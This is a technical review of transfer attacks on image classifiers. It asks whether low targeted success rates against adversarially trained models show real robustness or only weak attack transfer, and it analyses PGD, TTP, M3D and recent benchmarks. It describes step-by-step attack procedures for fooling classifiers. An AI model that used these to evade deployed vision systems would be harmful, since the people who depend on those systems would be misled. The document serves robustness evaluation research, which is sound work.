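# Low attack success rates against robustly trained models: genuine robustness or weak attack transfer

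## Transfer attacks, robust training and two readings of a low success rate

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In image classification, the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labels "gibbon" after a little computed noise is added. Adversarial examples also tend to transfer, meaning that an example made to fool one classifier will often fool another with a different architecture and different training data. An attacker can therefore prepare an example on a model they control and then try it on a model whose internals they have never seen.

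Developers have responded by training models to resist such alterations. Transferred examples succeed much less often against these models, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The model may classify the image correctly under every small alteration, or the attack, which was prepared on a different model, may have missed an alteration that would fool this one. In the second case, a better attack would succeed.

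### Budgets, goals and access

A digital image x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a second list of the same length, and gives the classifier the sum x + δ. Without a limit on δ, the attacker could replace the panda with a real gibbon. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, therefore count x + δ as an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it and its distance from x is at most some small ε. This limit, called the attack budget, is assumed to be small enough that the perturbation doesn't change the image's true class.

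Two measures of the distance recur. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 means that no value moves by more than 16 of those 255 steps, though all of them may move that far at once. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total but not how the attacker distributes it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, the attacker can shift every value by about 2 steps of 255, or change nine values from minimum to maximum and leave the rest alone. Because the same number allows very different changes under the two norms, a budget is meaningful only when its norm is given.

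Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a particular wrong class chosen beforehand, called the target class. Much of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An attacker whose target is "gibbon" fails if the model outputs "sloth bear", even though that answer is also wrong. A low targeted success rate therefore doesn't show how often the attack causes other errors.

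The last distinction is the attacker's access to the model, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses to classify attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how each pixel value affects the output. In a query attack, they can only submit images and read the answers. Some services return a confidence score for every class, from which an attacker can estimate the effect of small changes by trial. Others return only the winning label, so the attacker has to search for the boundary between two classes by trial. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and then presents it to the target model, whose internals they can't see. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines transfer strictly, with full access to the surrogate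 and no access to the target model's parameters, gradients or answers. NIST also includes the case in which the attacker first trains the surrogate on answers collected from the target model. The term "direct attack" covers white-box and query attacks, which both work on the target model itself.

### Projected gradient descent on a surrogate

Most transfer attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). Let L(θₛ, x, c) be the loss of a surrogate with weights θₛ on image x and class c. The loss is small when the surrogate gives class c a high probability. For a targeted attack with target class t, the attacker proceeds as follows.

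1. Pick a random starting point x₀ within the attack budget, by adding to each value of x a random amount between −ε and +ε and cutting off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1.
2. Run the current image xₖ through the surrogate and compute the loss for the target class, L(θₛ, xₖ, t).
3. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the image. The gradient holds one number per value, and its sign shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
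4. Move every value by a fixed small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Project: return any value that has drifted more than ε from the original image to the nearest permitted value, and cut the result off at 0 and 1 again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, keep the image with the best loss, and present it to the target model.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 5 are

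$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta_s, x_k, t))\big).$$

An untargeted attack replaces t with the true class y and the minus sign with a plus, so it increases the loss on the true class instead of decreasing the loss on a chosen wrong one. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, gives both forms for the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, a predecessor of PGD that takes a single step of size ε. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

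For classifiers, Wang and colleagues take ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, so with a budget of 16/255 each step is 4/255. An original pixel value of 120 can then end anywhere from 104 to 136. If the random start sets it to 111 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it reaches 135 after six steps. The seventh step would take it to 139, so the projection sets it back to 136.

The formula uses the surrogate's weights, θₛ, and not the target model's. Replacing θₛ with the target's weights, and changing nothing else, gives a white-box attack. With θₛ in place, the procedure optimises against the surrogate, and running it for longer only produces a better attack on the surrogate. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) criticise transfer as a test of robustness on these grounds in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They argue that even with unlimited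 optimisation, an example that fools one classifier need not fool another, unless something guarantees that the two are alike.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training brings the attack into the training of the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

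In the inner problem, the attacker takes an image x with true class y and seeks the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss within an allowed set S, such as all perturbations of at most 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the outer problem, the developer chooses weights θ to minimize the average loss on these perturbed images. In practice, the developer alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, they run PGD against the current model, then update the weights using the perturbed images and their correct labels.

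If the developer could solve the inner problem exactly and reduce the resulting loss to nearly zero, no perturbation in S would fool the model on the data in question. But PGD finds only a local maximum, and S may contain a worse perturbation. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that gradient-based attacks would not find much better maxima than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated ones could exist. The objective also covers only perturbations in S, whose size is the training budget, so training a model at 4/255 does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who may use 16/255.

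Augmentation training also alters the training images, but at random or by a fixed recipe, without searching for the alteration that would cause the most error. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) makes variants of each image by blending several chains of operations such as rotation, and penalises the model when its predictions differ across them. Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs repainted in the styles of artworks. Developers usually use augmentation to help a model cope with unforeseen blur, noise or weather.

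### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

An evaluation uses one target model and a set of test images, each with a target class. For each image x, let V(x) be 1 if some perturbation within the attack budget makes the model output the target class, and 0 otherwise. The average of V(x) is the vulnerability rate, which is the quantity of interest. Let T(x) be 1 if the transferred example succeeded and 0 otherwise, and define D(x) the same way for a direct attack. Their averages are the transfer success rate and the direct success rate.

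A successful example is itself a perturbation of the kind that V(x) is about. It makes no difference how the attacker came by it: with the model's own gradients, on somebody else's model, or by luck. So T(x) can never exceed V(x), and neither can D(x). Averaged over the images this gives

$$\text{vulnerability rate} \;\ge\; \max(\text{transfer success rate},\ \text{direct success rate}).$$

Counting every image that at least one of the attacks broke can give a slightly better bound, since the two attacks may break different images. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting image by image in this way rather than comparing averages. The bound has conditions that are easy to overlook. The attacks must use the same images, budget and goal, and the model must have classified each image correctly before the attack, or an ordinary mistake may be counted as a successful attack. Wang and colleagues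 meet the last condition by keeping only images that every model under comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

A transfer success rate puts no upper bound on the vulnerability rate. Even if no transferred example succeeds, the vulnerability rate could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. At 16/255 each value of an image can take up to 33 settings, so an image with 150,528 values has up to 33 to the power of 150,528 permitted variants, and a failed example eliminates only one. A failed direct attack proves no more. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because establishing it requires showing that no attack works. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, note that computing the exact share of images on which a classifier withstands every permitted perturbation is intractable in general, and NP-hard under the usual norms even for a single-layer network.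 The robust accuracy that researchers publish is the share of images still classified correctly under the strongest attack they tried, and is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. Only a mathematical proof that no successful perturbation exists can bound the vulnerability rate from above, and such proofs remain hard to obtain for large networks.

A failed attack can still be evidence of robustness, though not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attack would have found adversarial examples if the model had any, a question Uesato and colleagues ask of every evaluation. A white-box attack often would have found them, unless the model's gradients mislead it, a condition known as gradient masking. For a transfer attack, it depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target model, which the transfer rate alone does not reveal.

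### The normalised transfer rate

One way to judge the test is to set the transfer attack beside a direct attack on the same model. Wang and colleagues define the normalised transfer rate as

$$\text{normalised transfer rate} = \frac{\text{transfer success rate}}{\text{white-box success rate on the same target model}},$$

with both rates measured at the same attack budget. They introduce it for comparisons between target models that differ in their own robustness, since a model that hardly any attack can break will show few transfer successes whatever the quality of the transfer.

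Two hypothetical models, A and B, both classify the same 100 images correctly. An attacker uses a surrogate model to make one targeted example per image, and 2 of the 100 succeed on each model. A white-box attack with the same budget and target classes then succeeds on 95 images against model A and 4 against model B.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer successes | 2 | 2 |
| White-box successes | 95 | 4 |
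| Normalised transfer rate | about 2% | 50% |
| Failed transfers on images that the white-box attack broke | 93 to 95 | 2 to 4 |
| Images that neither attack broke | 3 to 5 | 94 to 96 |

The last two rows give ranges because the 2 transfer successes may or may not be among the images that the white-box attack broke. On model A, the transfer attack failed on at least 93 images for which a successful perturbation is known to exist, so the low rate there reflects a weak attack. On model B, as far as anyone can tell, few successful perturbations exist, and the transfer attack found up to half as many as the white-box attack did.

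The success rate depends on the denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the more common measure, the fooling rate, which divides the number of transfer successes by the number of examples that fooled the surrogate. If the attack had fooled the surrogate on all 100 images, the fooling rate would be 2% for both A and B.

A weak direct attack inflates the ratio, because the denominator, the direct success rate, is only a lower bound on the vulnerability rate. If model A had been tested with a weak white-box attack that broke 4 images, the ratio would have been 50% and A would have looked exactly like B. The ratio is undefined if the white-box attack breaks no images. It exceeds 100% if the white-box attack breaks fewer images than the transfer attack, which should not happen with a competent white-box attack and is a reason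 to suspect gradient masking. Small counts also make these rates imprecise. Two successes in 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run rate between about 0.2% and 7%, and model B's 50% is based on four images.

### Two readings

Suppose a paper reports only the 2%. On the first reading, the model is robust: for nearly all of the images, no perturbation within the budget produces the target class, so no attack of any kind will do much better. This is natural to believe of an adversarially trained model, because the developer minimised the loss at each step under the worst perturbation they could find. If that procedure works, successful perturbations should be scarce. But it may not have worked fully, since PGD only approximates the worst case and the attack budget may be larger than the training budget.

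On the second reading, successful perturbations exist, but the attack transferred poorly because the attacker searched for them on the wrong model. This is also plausible before any measurement. A targeted example transfers only if the same small perturbation makes both models predict the same one of 999 wrong classes, which is a demanding condition for two networks trained separately. Robust training may well make transfer harder by leaving a model less like the ordinarily trained networks that attackers tend to use as surrogates. It could therefore both reduce the number of successful perturbations and hide the remaining ones from a transfer attack, and either effect would lower the success rate.

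For any given image, a single successful adversarial example is enough to establish weak transfer, but failed attacks cannot establish robustness, however many there are. The weak-transfer reading still needs evidence, because it depends on a successful perturbation existing. Until someone finds one, a failed transfer supports that reading no more than it supports robustness.

Nor does one reading have to hold for the whole model. The share of failed transfers splits exactly into two parts:

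$$1 - \text{transfer success rate} = (1 - \text{vulnerability rate}) + (\text{vulnerability rate} - \text{transfer success rate}).$$

The first part consists of images on which the model is robust at that budget, and the second of images on which the attack missed an adversarial example within the budget. Uesato and colleagues define a counterpart to the second part in terms of loss and call it the model's obscurity to an attack. Both parts can be large at once. If a white-box attack on some third model breaks 40 of the 100 images, including the 2 that the transfer attack broke, then weak transfer certainly explains 38 of the 98 failures. The other 60 remain unexplained until a stronger attack breaks them or a proof shows that no attack within the budget can.

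## Published targeted success rates against robustly trained models

Both robust models and undefended networks have had targeted success rates of 2% or less. The earliest such rates came from undefended networks, so robust training cannot explain them.

### Early results on undefended networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, were the first to study whether target classes transfer between large ImageNet classifiers. They took five ordinarily trained networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph they chose a target class far from the true one in meaning. Every targeted example succeeded on the network it was made on, but each of the other networks assigned only 0% to 4% of them to the target class. Untargeted examples with perturbations of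 about the same size fooled the other networks 61% to 95% of the time.

Optimising each example against four of the networks at once and then testing it on the fifth raised the targeted success rate, while larger perturbations did not. The rate on the fifth network ranged from 11% for GoogLeNet to 46% for ResNet-50. On ResNet-152, it rose from at most 4% with a single surrogate to 38% with the other four networks as surrogates. ResNet-152 itself had not changed, so the earlier figure reflected the weakness of the attack. These rates aren't directly comparable with later ones, because Liu and colleagues set no ℓ∞ budget. Their perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23 steps of 255 with one surrogate and 30 with four, whereas a budget of 16/255 limits that size to 16.

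*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised in 2017. The organisers ran 65 targeted and 91 untargeted attacks against 107 defences, using 5,000 unpublished images and attack budgets between 4/255 and 16/255. Averaged over the defences, the best untargeted attack succeeded 78% of the time and the best targeted attack 40%. For every targeted attack, there was at least one defence against which it never produced the target class.

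Even the 40% probably overstates transfer. The winning team had seen no transfer of target classes in its own tests, so it aimed its attack at several widely used public models instead. It presumably scored well wherever a defender had built on one of those models.

### TTP: training a generator for each target class

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, traced the poor results to what the attacks optimised. PGD pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary for the target class, and these boundaries differ between networks. Their method, TTP, instead makes the surrogate respond to the altered image as it does to real photographs of the target class. The attacker trains a separate neural network, called a generator, for each target class to make the alterations, while keeping the surrogate's weights fixed.

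1. Draw a batch of photographs to be altered, from a pool of 50,000, and a batch of real photographs of the target class, from a pool of 1,300.
2. Pass the first batch through the generator, which returns a new version of each photograph. Blur the result slightly to remove fine-grained noise, and bring back any value that lies more than ε from the original.
3. Feed the altered photographs and the target-class photographs to the surrogate, and convert its outputs into probabilities.
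4. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and adjust the generator to reduce the difference.
5. Repeat for 20 passes through the data. After that, the generator can alter any new image in a single step.

The measure in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they separate. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so Naseer and colleagues add up both orders:

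$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P').$$

P′ stands for the altered photographs and Q for real photographs of the target class. Q covers all of the surrogate's outputs, so it can capture that fire trucks look a little like tow trucks, which a loss on the single class "fire truck" ignores. The full objective has two more terms. One repeats the comparison for rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the source photographs, and the other compares how similar the images within each batch are to one another.

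TTP had a much higher success rate than PGD on ordinary networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, PGD made VGG-19 predict the target class for 0.92% of images, while TTP did so for 78.15%. Each figure is an average over ten target classes, with 49,950 images per class.

Naseer and colleagues then tried TTP on seven robustly trained ResNet-50 models. Three of these are augmentation-trained: one with AugMix, one on Stylized ImageNet alone (SIN), and one on a mixture of stylized and original photographs (SIN-IN). The other four are adversarially trained, each with a different training budget. The strongest version of the attack used an ensemble of four ordinary ResNets as surrogates, with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. It produced these targeted success rates:

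| Training of the target model | Attack budget 16/255 | Attack budget 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 88.79% | 89.96% |
| SIN-IN | 92.96% | 94.15% |
| SIN | 57.75% | 70.70% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.1 | 74.95% | 90.42% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.62% | 58.25% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.5 | 14.23% | 70.22% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1 | 1.24% | 34.21% |

The ℓ∞ training budgets of 0.5 and 1 appear in the paper without a unit, but they must be on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. On a 0-to-1 scale, a budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could learn from that. The ℓ2 budgets are presumably on the 0-to-1 scale, as is usual for that norm.

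### What "more robust" can mean here

The attacks therefore allowed much larger perturbations than those used in adversarial training. The attack budget of 16/255 is 32 times the training budget of one ℓ∞ model and 16 times that of the other. The gap can be even wider for the ℓ2 models. A perturbation that changes all 150,528 values of an image by 16/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 24, roughly 49 times the larger ℓ2 training budget and 243 times the smaller.

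Naseer and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models "are more robust to target attacks". The table alone doesn't support this. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness to perturbations larger than the training budget, and the table includes no direct attacks on the robust models to show how far their robustness extends.

Some of the rates also don't fit the conclusion. At 16/255, the attack succeeded more often against the adversarially trained model with the smallest ℓ2 budget than against the SIN model. At 32/255, it succeeded on 70.70% of images against SIN and 70.22% against the ℓ∞ 0.5 model. Naseer and colleagues cite the 70.70% figure, rounded to 71%, as a sign that SIN remains vulnerable, but by that standard the ℓ∞ 0.5 model is vulnerable too.

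The two ℓ∞ models also differ surprisingly from each other. Raising the training budget from 0.5/255 to 1/255 cut the success rate at 16/255 from 14.23% to 1.24%. For robustness alone to explain this, the extra 0.5/255 would have to remove most of the successful perturbations that TTP could find at 16/255. That is possible, because robustness can extend beyond the training budget, but the larger budget may also have made transfer from ordinary ResNets harder.

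Doubling the attack budget from 16/255 to 32/255 raised the targeted success rate on the ℓ∞ 1 model from 1.24% to 34.21%. The true share of vulnerable images can't fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. At 32/255, that share is at least 34.21%. These rates don't show how large a perturbation each image needs. Some images may need one close to 32/255, while others may need only 5/255. For the latter, the attack may have needed the larger budget only because the attacker built it on a different model from the one being tested.

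### M3D: a stronger attack on the same models

One way to investigate further is to leave the target models and the budget alone and improve the attack. Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*. They start from a bound on how badly a transfer attack can fail. Let the error of a model be the extent to which its answers on the adversarial examples depart from the target class, and let d(h, h′) be the disagreement between two models on those examples. Then, for a surrogate hₛ and a target model h_b,

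$$\text{error}(h_b) \;\le\; \text{error}(h_s) + \max_{h,\,h' \in H} d(h,h') + \Omega.$$

H is the set of all classifiers that do well on the ordinary task, and Ω is a minor term that comes from estimating the other quantities on a finite sample. The reasoning follows the triangle inequality. The target model's distance from the target class is at most the surrogate's distance from that class plus the distance between the two models. The attacker can't measure the distance between the models, but it is at most the distance between the two most different models in H.

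Most attacks reduce only the surrogate's error. M3D, the method of Zhao and colleagues, also tries to reduce the largest disagreement between two surrogates. The attacker trains a generator together with the surrogates, which both start as ordinary ResNet-50 models in these experiments. The attacker trains the surrogates to disagree as much as possible about the current adversarial images while still classifying clean photographs correctly, then trains the generator to make both surrogates output the target class and agree with each other. These steps alternate, so the generator keeps training against new disagreements.

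Zhao and colleagues ran M3D on the seven robust models and compared the results with figures Naseer and colleagues had published for earlier attacks. One of those attacks is GAP, a 2018 method that trains a generator on the surrogate's ordinary classification loss for the target class. All the rates below are for a budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 surrogates, without the larger ensemble.

| Training of the target model | GAP | TTP | M3D |
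|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 51.57% | 73.09% | 90.09% |
| SIN-IN | 76.92% | 87.40% | 95.57% |
| SIN | 12.96% | 30.17% | 65.36% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.1 | 23.41% | 45.40% | 67.13% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.92% | 1.99% | 4.10% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 0.5 | 1.88% | 4.63% | 7.82% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 1 | 0.34% | 0.56% | 0.85% |

Against the same SIN model, M3D succeeded on 65.36% of attempts and GAP on only 12.96%, where each attempt pairs an image with a target class. Because the model was unchanged, it was vulnerable on at least 65.36% of attempts under either attack. GAP failed on 87.04% of attempts, and on at least 52.40% of all attempts, or about 60% of its failures, a successful perturbation was available. Treating GAP's failures as robustness would therefore suggest that the model was robust in 87% of cases, when the true figure is at most 35%.

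The argument does not depend on why M3D is stronger, but Zhao and colleagues also tested where the improvement came from. Their generator reached 24.18% on the SIN model with one fixed surrogate and 31.48% with two trainable surrogates that were not pushed to disagree. The full method, which does push them to disagree, reached 65.36%. Most of the gain therefore came from this disagreement, which prepares the attack for differences between models.

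### A rate that hardly moves

On the ℓ∞ 1 model, the same change of attack raised the rate only from 0.34% to 0.85%. The rate more than doubled, and the rise is real, since each figure is based on nearly 500,000 attempts. But we learn very little about the model from it, because the best lower bound on the vulnerability rate at 16/255 is still the 1.24% from TTP's ensemble. The remaining 98.76% of attempts may have failed because the model is robust or because the attack transferred poorly.

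GAP, TTP and M3D are successively better attacks, but their failures are weaker evidence of robustness than three independent failures would be. All three learned their perturbations on ordinary ResNet-50 models, and none used a surrogate with even slight adversarial training, so anything that makes such perturbations ineffective on this target model would defeat all three. M3D exposes its generator to differences between models, and in theory its bound covers robust models as well, since they belong to H. In practice, its two retrained copies of an ordinary ResNet-50 only approximate the largest disagreement in H, and nothing in their training pushes either of them towards robustness.

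At 32/255, better attacks did raise the success rate on the same model. GAP reached 6.36%, TTP with a single surrogate 16.35%, M3D 22.84%, and TTP with its ensemble 34.21%. So at that budget, GAP failed to find an existing successful perturbation in at least 27.85% of attempts. Improving transfer can therefore matter for this model, even though the rate barely changed at 16/255. Either few successful perturbations exist at the smaller budget, or all of these attacks were still too weak to find them.

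*Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested untargeted attacks at 16/255 on robust ResNet-50 models of the same kinds, including one adversarially trained at ℓ∞ 1. An older transfer attack, the skip gradient method, made that model misclassify 5.40% of images. Zhu and colleagues reached 63.16% by retraining the surrogate so that its gradients followed the distribution of real images in each class, which lets PGD push an image away from what is typical of its class.

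A low untargeted rate on this kind of model was therefore largely due to poor transfer. The model may have misclassified some of the images without any attack, because Zhu and colleagues required only the source models to classify them correctly. But such mistakes can hardly explain the difference, since they would normally have counted as successes for the older attack too. The result shows that a perturbation of up to 16 steps can move the model off the correct class for most images, but it doesn't show that one can move the model to a class the attacker chooses.

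### Rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have raised targeted success rates considerably, but mainly on undefended models. The attack in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) needs neither a generator nor extra training data. It optimises each image separately over 300 iterations, while disturbing the surrogate's inner layers with features from other images and with noise chosen to counteract the attack. An adversarial example that still works under these disturbances depends less on the details of one network.

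With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the strongest version averages 79.5% success on ten convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and about 77% on the other nine. It averages 29.8% on five transformers. Liang and colleagues report no results on robustly trained models, so these averages can't be compared with the 1.24% or the 0.85%.

Liang and colleagues also report results on an undefended model, the ordinary vision transformer ViT. The attack made on ResNet-50 succeeds against ViT for only 6.8% of images, slightly less than TTP's ensemble achieved on the adversarially trained ℓ2 0.5 model. Adding LeViT, a network that combines convolutions with transformer layers, as a second surrogate raised the rate to 51.5%, and an attack made on ViT itself succeeds for 96.0%. A model with almost no robustness at this budget can therefore still show a targeted success rate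 of only 7%.

In July 2026 Wang and colleagues reported even lower rates between ordinary models. They made targeted examples on ResNet-50 at 16/255 with seven attacks and tested them on three newer architectures. Six of the attacks averaged between 0.0% and 1.6%, and the seventh, which transforms the input image in varied ways, averaged 11.7%. PGD averaged 0.0% even though it succeeded on the surrogate for 99.4% of images. The attacks ran for only ten steps, which may partly explain the low rates. Zhu and colleagues use 300 steps for targeted attacks because these take longer to converge, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, also uses 300. That benchmark includes adversarial training among its five defences, so newer attacks can be tested on a common robust model.

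Published work from 2025 and 2026 seems not to have repeated the TTP and M3D measurements on adversarially trained models, so it is unclear how much a current attack would change the 1.24% figure. Recent results on robust models mostly concern untargeted attacks. Wang and colleagues found that untargeted attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to an adversarially trained one succeeded 0.4% to 2.2% of the time at 4/255, while a white-box attack reached 32.2%. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that, at a budget of 16, adversarially trained models retain an average accuracy of 48.09% on examples transferred from ordinary surrogates and 13.16% on examples from adversarially trained ones.

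## How the metric, the budget and the test images change the rate

The average accuracy of 48.09% in *Defense That Attacks* implies an error rate of about 52%, but that includes errors the models make without an attack. The adversarially trained models misclassify about 35% to 40% of unaltered photographs. The transferred examples caused errors on only about 20% to 26% of the photographs the models had classified correctly. Papers differ in how they treat the earlier errors, and also in budget and sample size, so the reported strength of the same attack can vary between papers.

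### Counting rules

Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, and an attacker then gives it a targeted example made from each image. The model now mislabels 3 of the 60, one of them as the target class. Of the 40 images it already misclassified, 28 keep their old label, 10 get a different wrong label (never the target class) and 2 are now classified correctly.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
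|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, all images | 41 of 100 | 41% |
| Any change of prediction, all images | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Any wrong label, only images classified correctly beforehand | 3 of 60 | 5% |
| The target class, only images classified correctly beforehand | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |

An attack that did nothing at all would still score 40% under the first rule and 0% under the others.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark of transfer attacks, uses the first rule for untargeted attacks. Djilani and colleagues count any change of prediction as a success, because they want a measure that does not depend on how accurate each model was before the attack. Their rule excludes errors that the attack leaves unchanged, but it includes changes from one wrong class to another and even from a wrong class to the right one.

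Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping only images that every model classifies correctly. However, these images are probably easier than average and further from the boundaries between classes, so success rates on them may be lower than on all the images that one particular model classifies correctly.

### The floor in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark includes 19 attacks that transform the image while computing the gradient, such as by resizing, rotating or warping it. All are untargeted and use an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255 and the same 1,000 images. On the adversarially trained model, 18 of the 19 success rates lie between 40.3% and 50.5%, while the same 18 attacks range from 15.2% to 63.2% on the undefended transformer ViT.

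I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained model and 7.5% on ViT, which is undefended. The robust model's higher score probably reflects the roughly 40% of images it gets wrong without any attack, rather than greater harm from weak attacks.

The benchmark cites Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), *Fast is better than free*, as the source of its adversarially trained model. They trained ResNet-50 against a fast single-step attack from a random starting point. Their model classifies 60.90% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly with a training budget of 2/255, and 55.45% with 4/255. The clean error, the share of unaltered images that a model gets wrong, is therefore 39.1% or 44.6%.

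The 39.1% figure fits the floor closely. The lowest untargeted rate on this model in the benchmark is 38.4%, and with 1,000 images a 0.7-percentage-point difference is well within sampling error. But the benchmark does not specify the training budget. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), another transfer study, attacks the 4/255 version and calls that budget the most common on ImageNet. If the benchmark also used 4/255, the model must do better on these 1,000 images than on ImageNet in general, because more than half of the 19 rates are below 44.6%.

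An earlier version of the benchmark shows how much the choice of images matters. In 2024 the project's software page, *TransferAttack*, described a set of 1,000 images, one per class. For each class, the developers chose an image that all their models classified correctly or, if there was none, one that most of them did. Weak attacks then succeeded against the adversarially trained model about 30% of the time, with I-FGSM at 30.3%. The developers also used a different surrogate, ResNet-18, but the easier images are the likelier reason that all the weak attacks had lower success rates than in the later version.

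Targeted attacks provide a further check, because the model's existing errors rarely match the target class. If errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes, a clean error of 39.1% would produce the target class for only 0.04% of images. The floor should therefore disappear when only target-class predictions count as successes, and it does. Of the benchmark's 25 targeted results on this model, 24 lie between 0.0% and 0.3%. These include TTP and M3D at 0.2% each, though the original TTP and M3D experiments used different robust models.

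Clean error thus accounts for nearly all of the 40%. To see what remains, let r be the published wrong-label rate and e the clean error on the same images. Earlier errors can contribute at most e to r, so the share of correctly classified images that the attack broke is at least

$$\frac{r-e}{1-e}.$$

The last column below applies this with e = 39.1%, which is an estimate for these images.

| Attack | Rate on VGG-16 | Rate on ViT | Rate on the adversarially trained model | Broken, of images correct beforehand |
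|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 61.5% | 15.2% | 40.3% | at least 2% |
| DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 41.4% | at least 4% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 54.3% | 44.8% | at least 9% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 59.8% | 50.5% | at least 19% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% | at least 36% |

The estimated effect of the attacks on the adversarially trained model varies from about 2% to 36%, even though the published rates look almost the same. The absolute numbers depend on e, especially for the weak attacks.

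### OPS, the exception

OPS averages gradients over many random transformations and small random changes to the adversarial example. Clean error alone cannot explain its 60.9% success rate, because even if the clean error were 44.6%, OPS would have broken at least 29% of the images that the model had classified correctly. OPS is also the strongest of the 19 attacks on ViT and on all five defences, so its result here is consistent with it being a stronger attack in general. DRA, which Zhu and colleagues built by retraining the surrogate, appears in another of the benchmark's tables and scores higher, at 70.8%. If the clean error is 39.1%, DRA broke at least 52% of the correctly classified images.

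OPS is also the exception among the 25 targeted results. Its 45.2% is by far the highest targeted transfer rate reported on this model, but the figure is doubtful. In the same row of the table, OPS produces the target class for only 13.0% to 34.3% of images on the seven undefended models other than the surrogate, yet for 36.3% to 70.0% on the five defences. For every other attack in the table, the adversarially trained model is among the hardest to fool. A rate of 45.2% would be unremarkable if it counted every wrong label, so the benchmark may have applied the untargeted rule to the defences in this row. Until someone repeats the measurement, the result is weak evidence that targeted attacks transfer to robust models.

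### Why a large untargeted budget is a poor test of transfer

The limit of 16/255 goes back at least to *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. They attacked Inception v3, an undefended network, with budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. In later experiments they used 16/255 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if at all, and the attacks still caused many errors. They did not base the limit on any analysis of transfer.

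Wang and colleagues argue that untargeted attacks at this size can exaggerate transfer. A perturbation of 16 steps may damage edges and textures that every classifier relies on. Different models may then all make errors without sharing any weakness that the attacker found on the surrogate, but the untargeted rule counts all of these errors as successful transfer.

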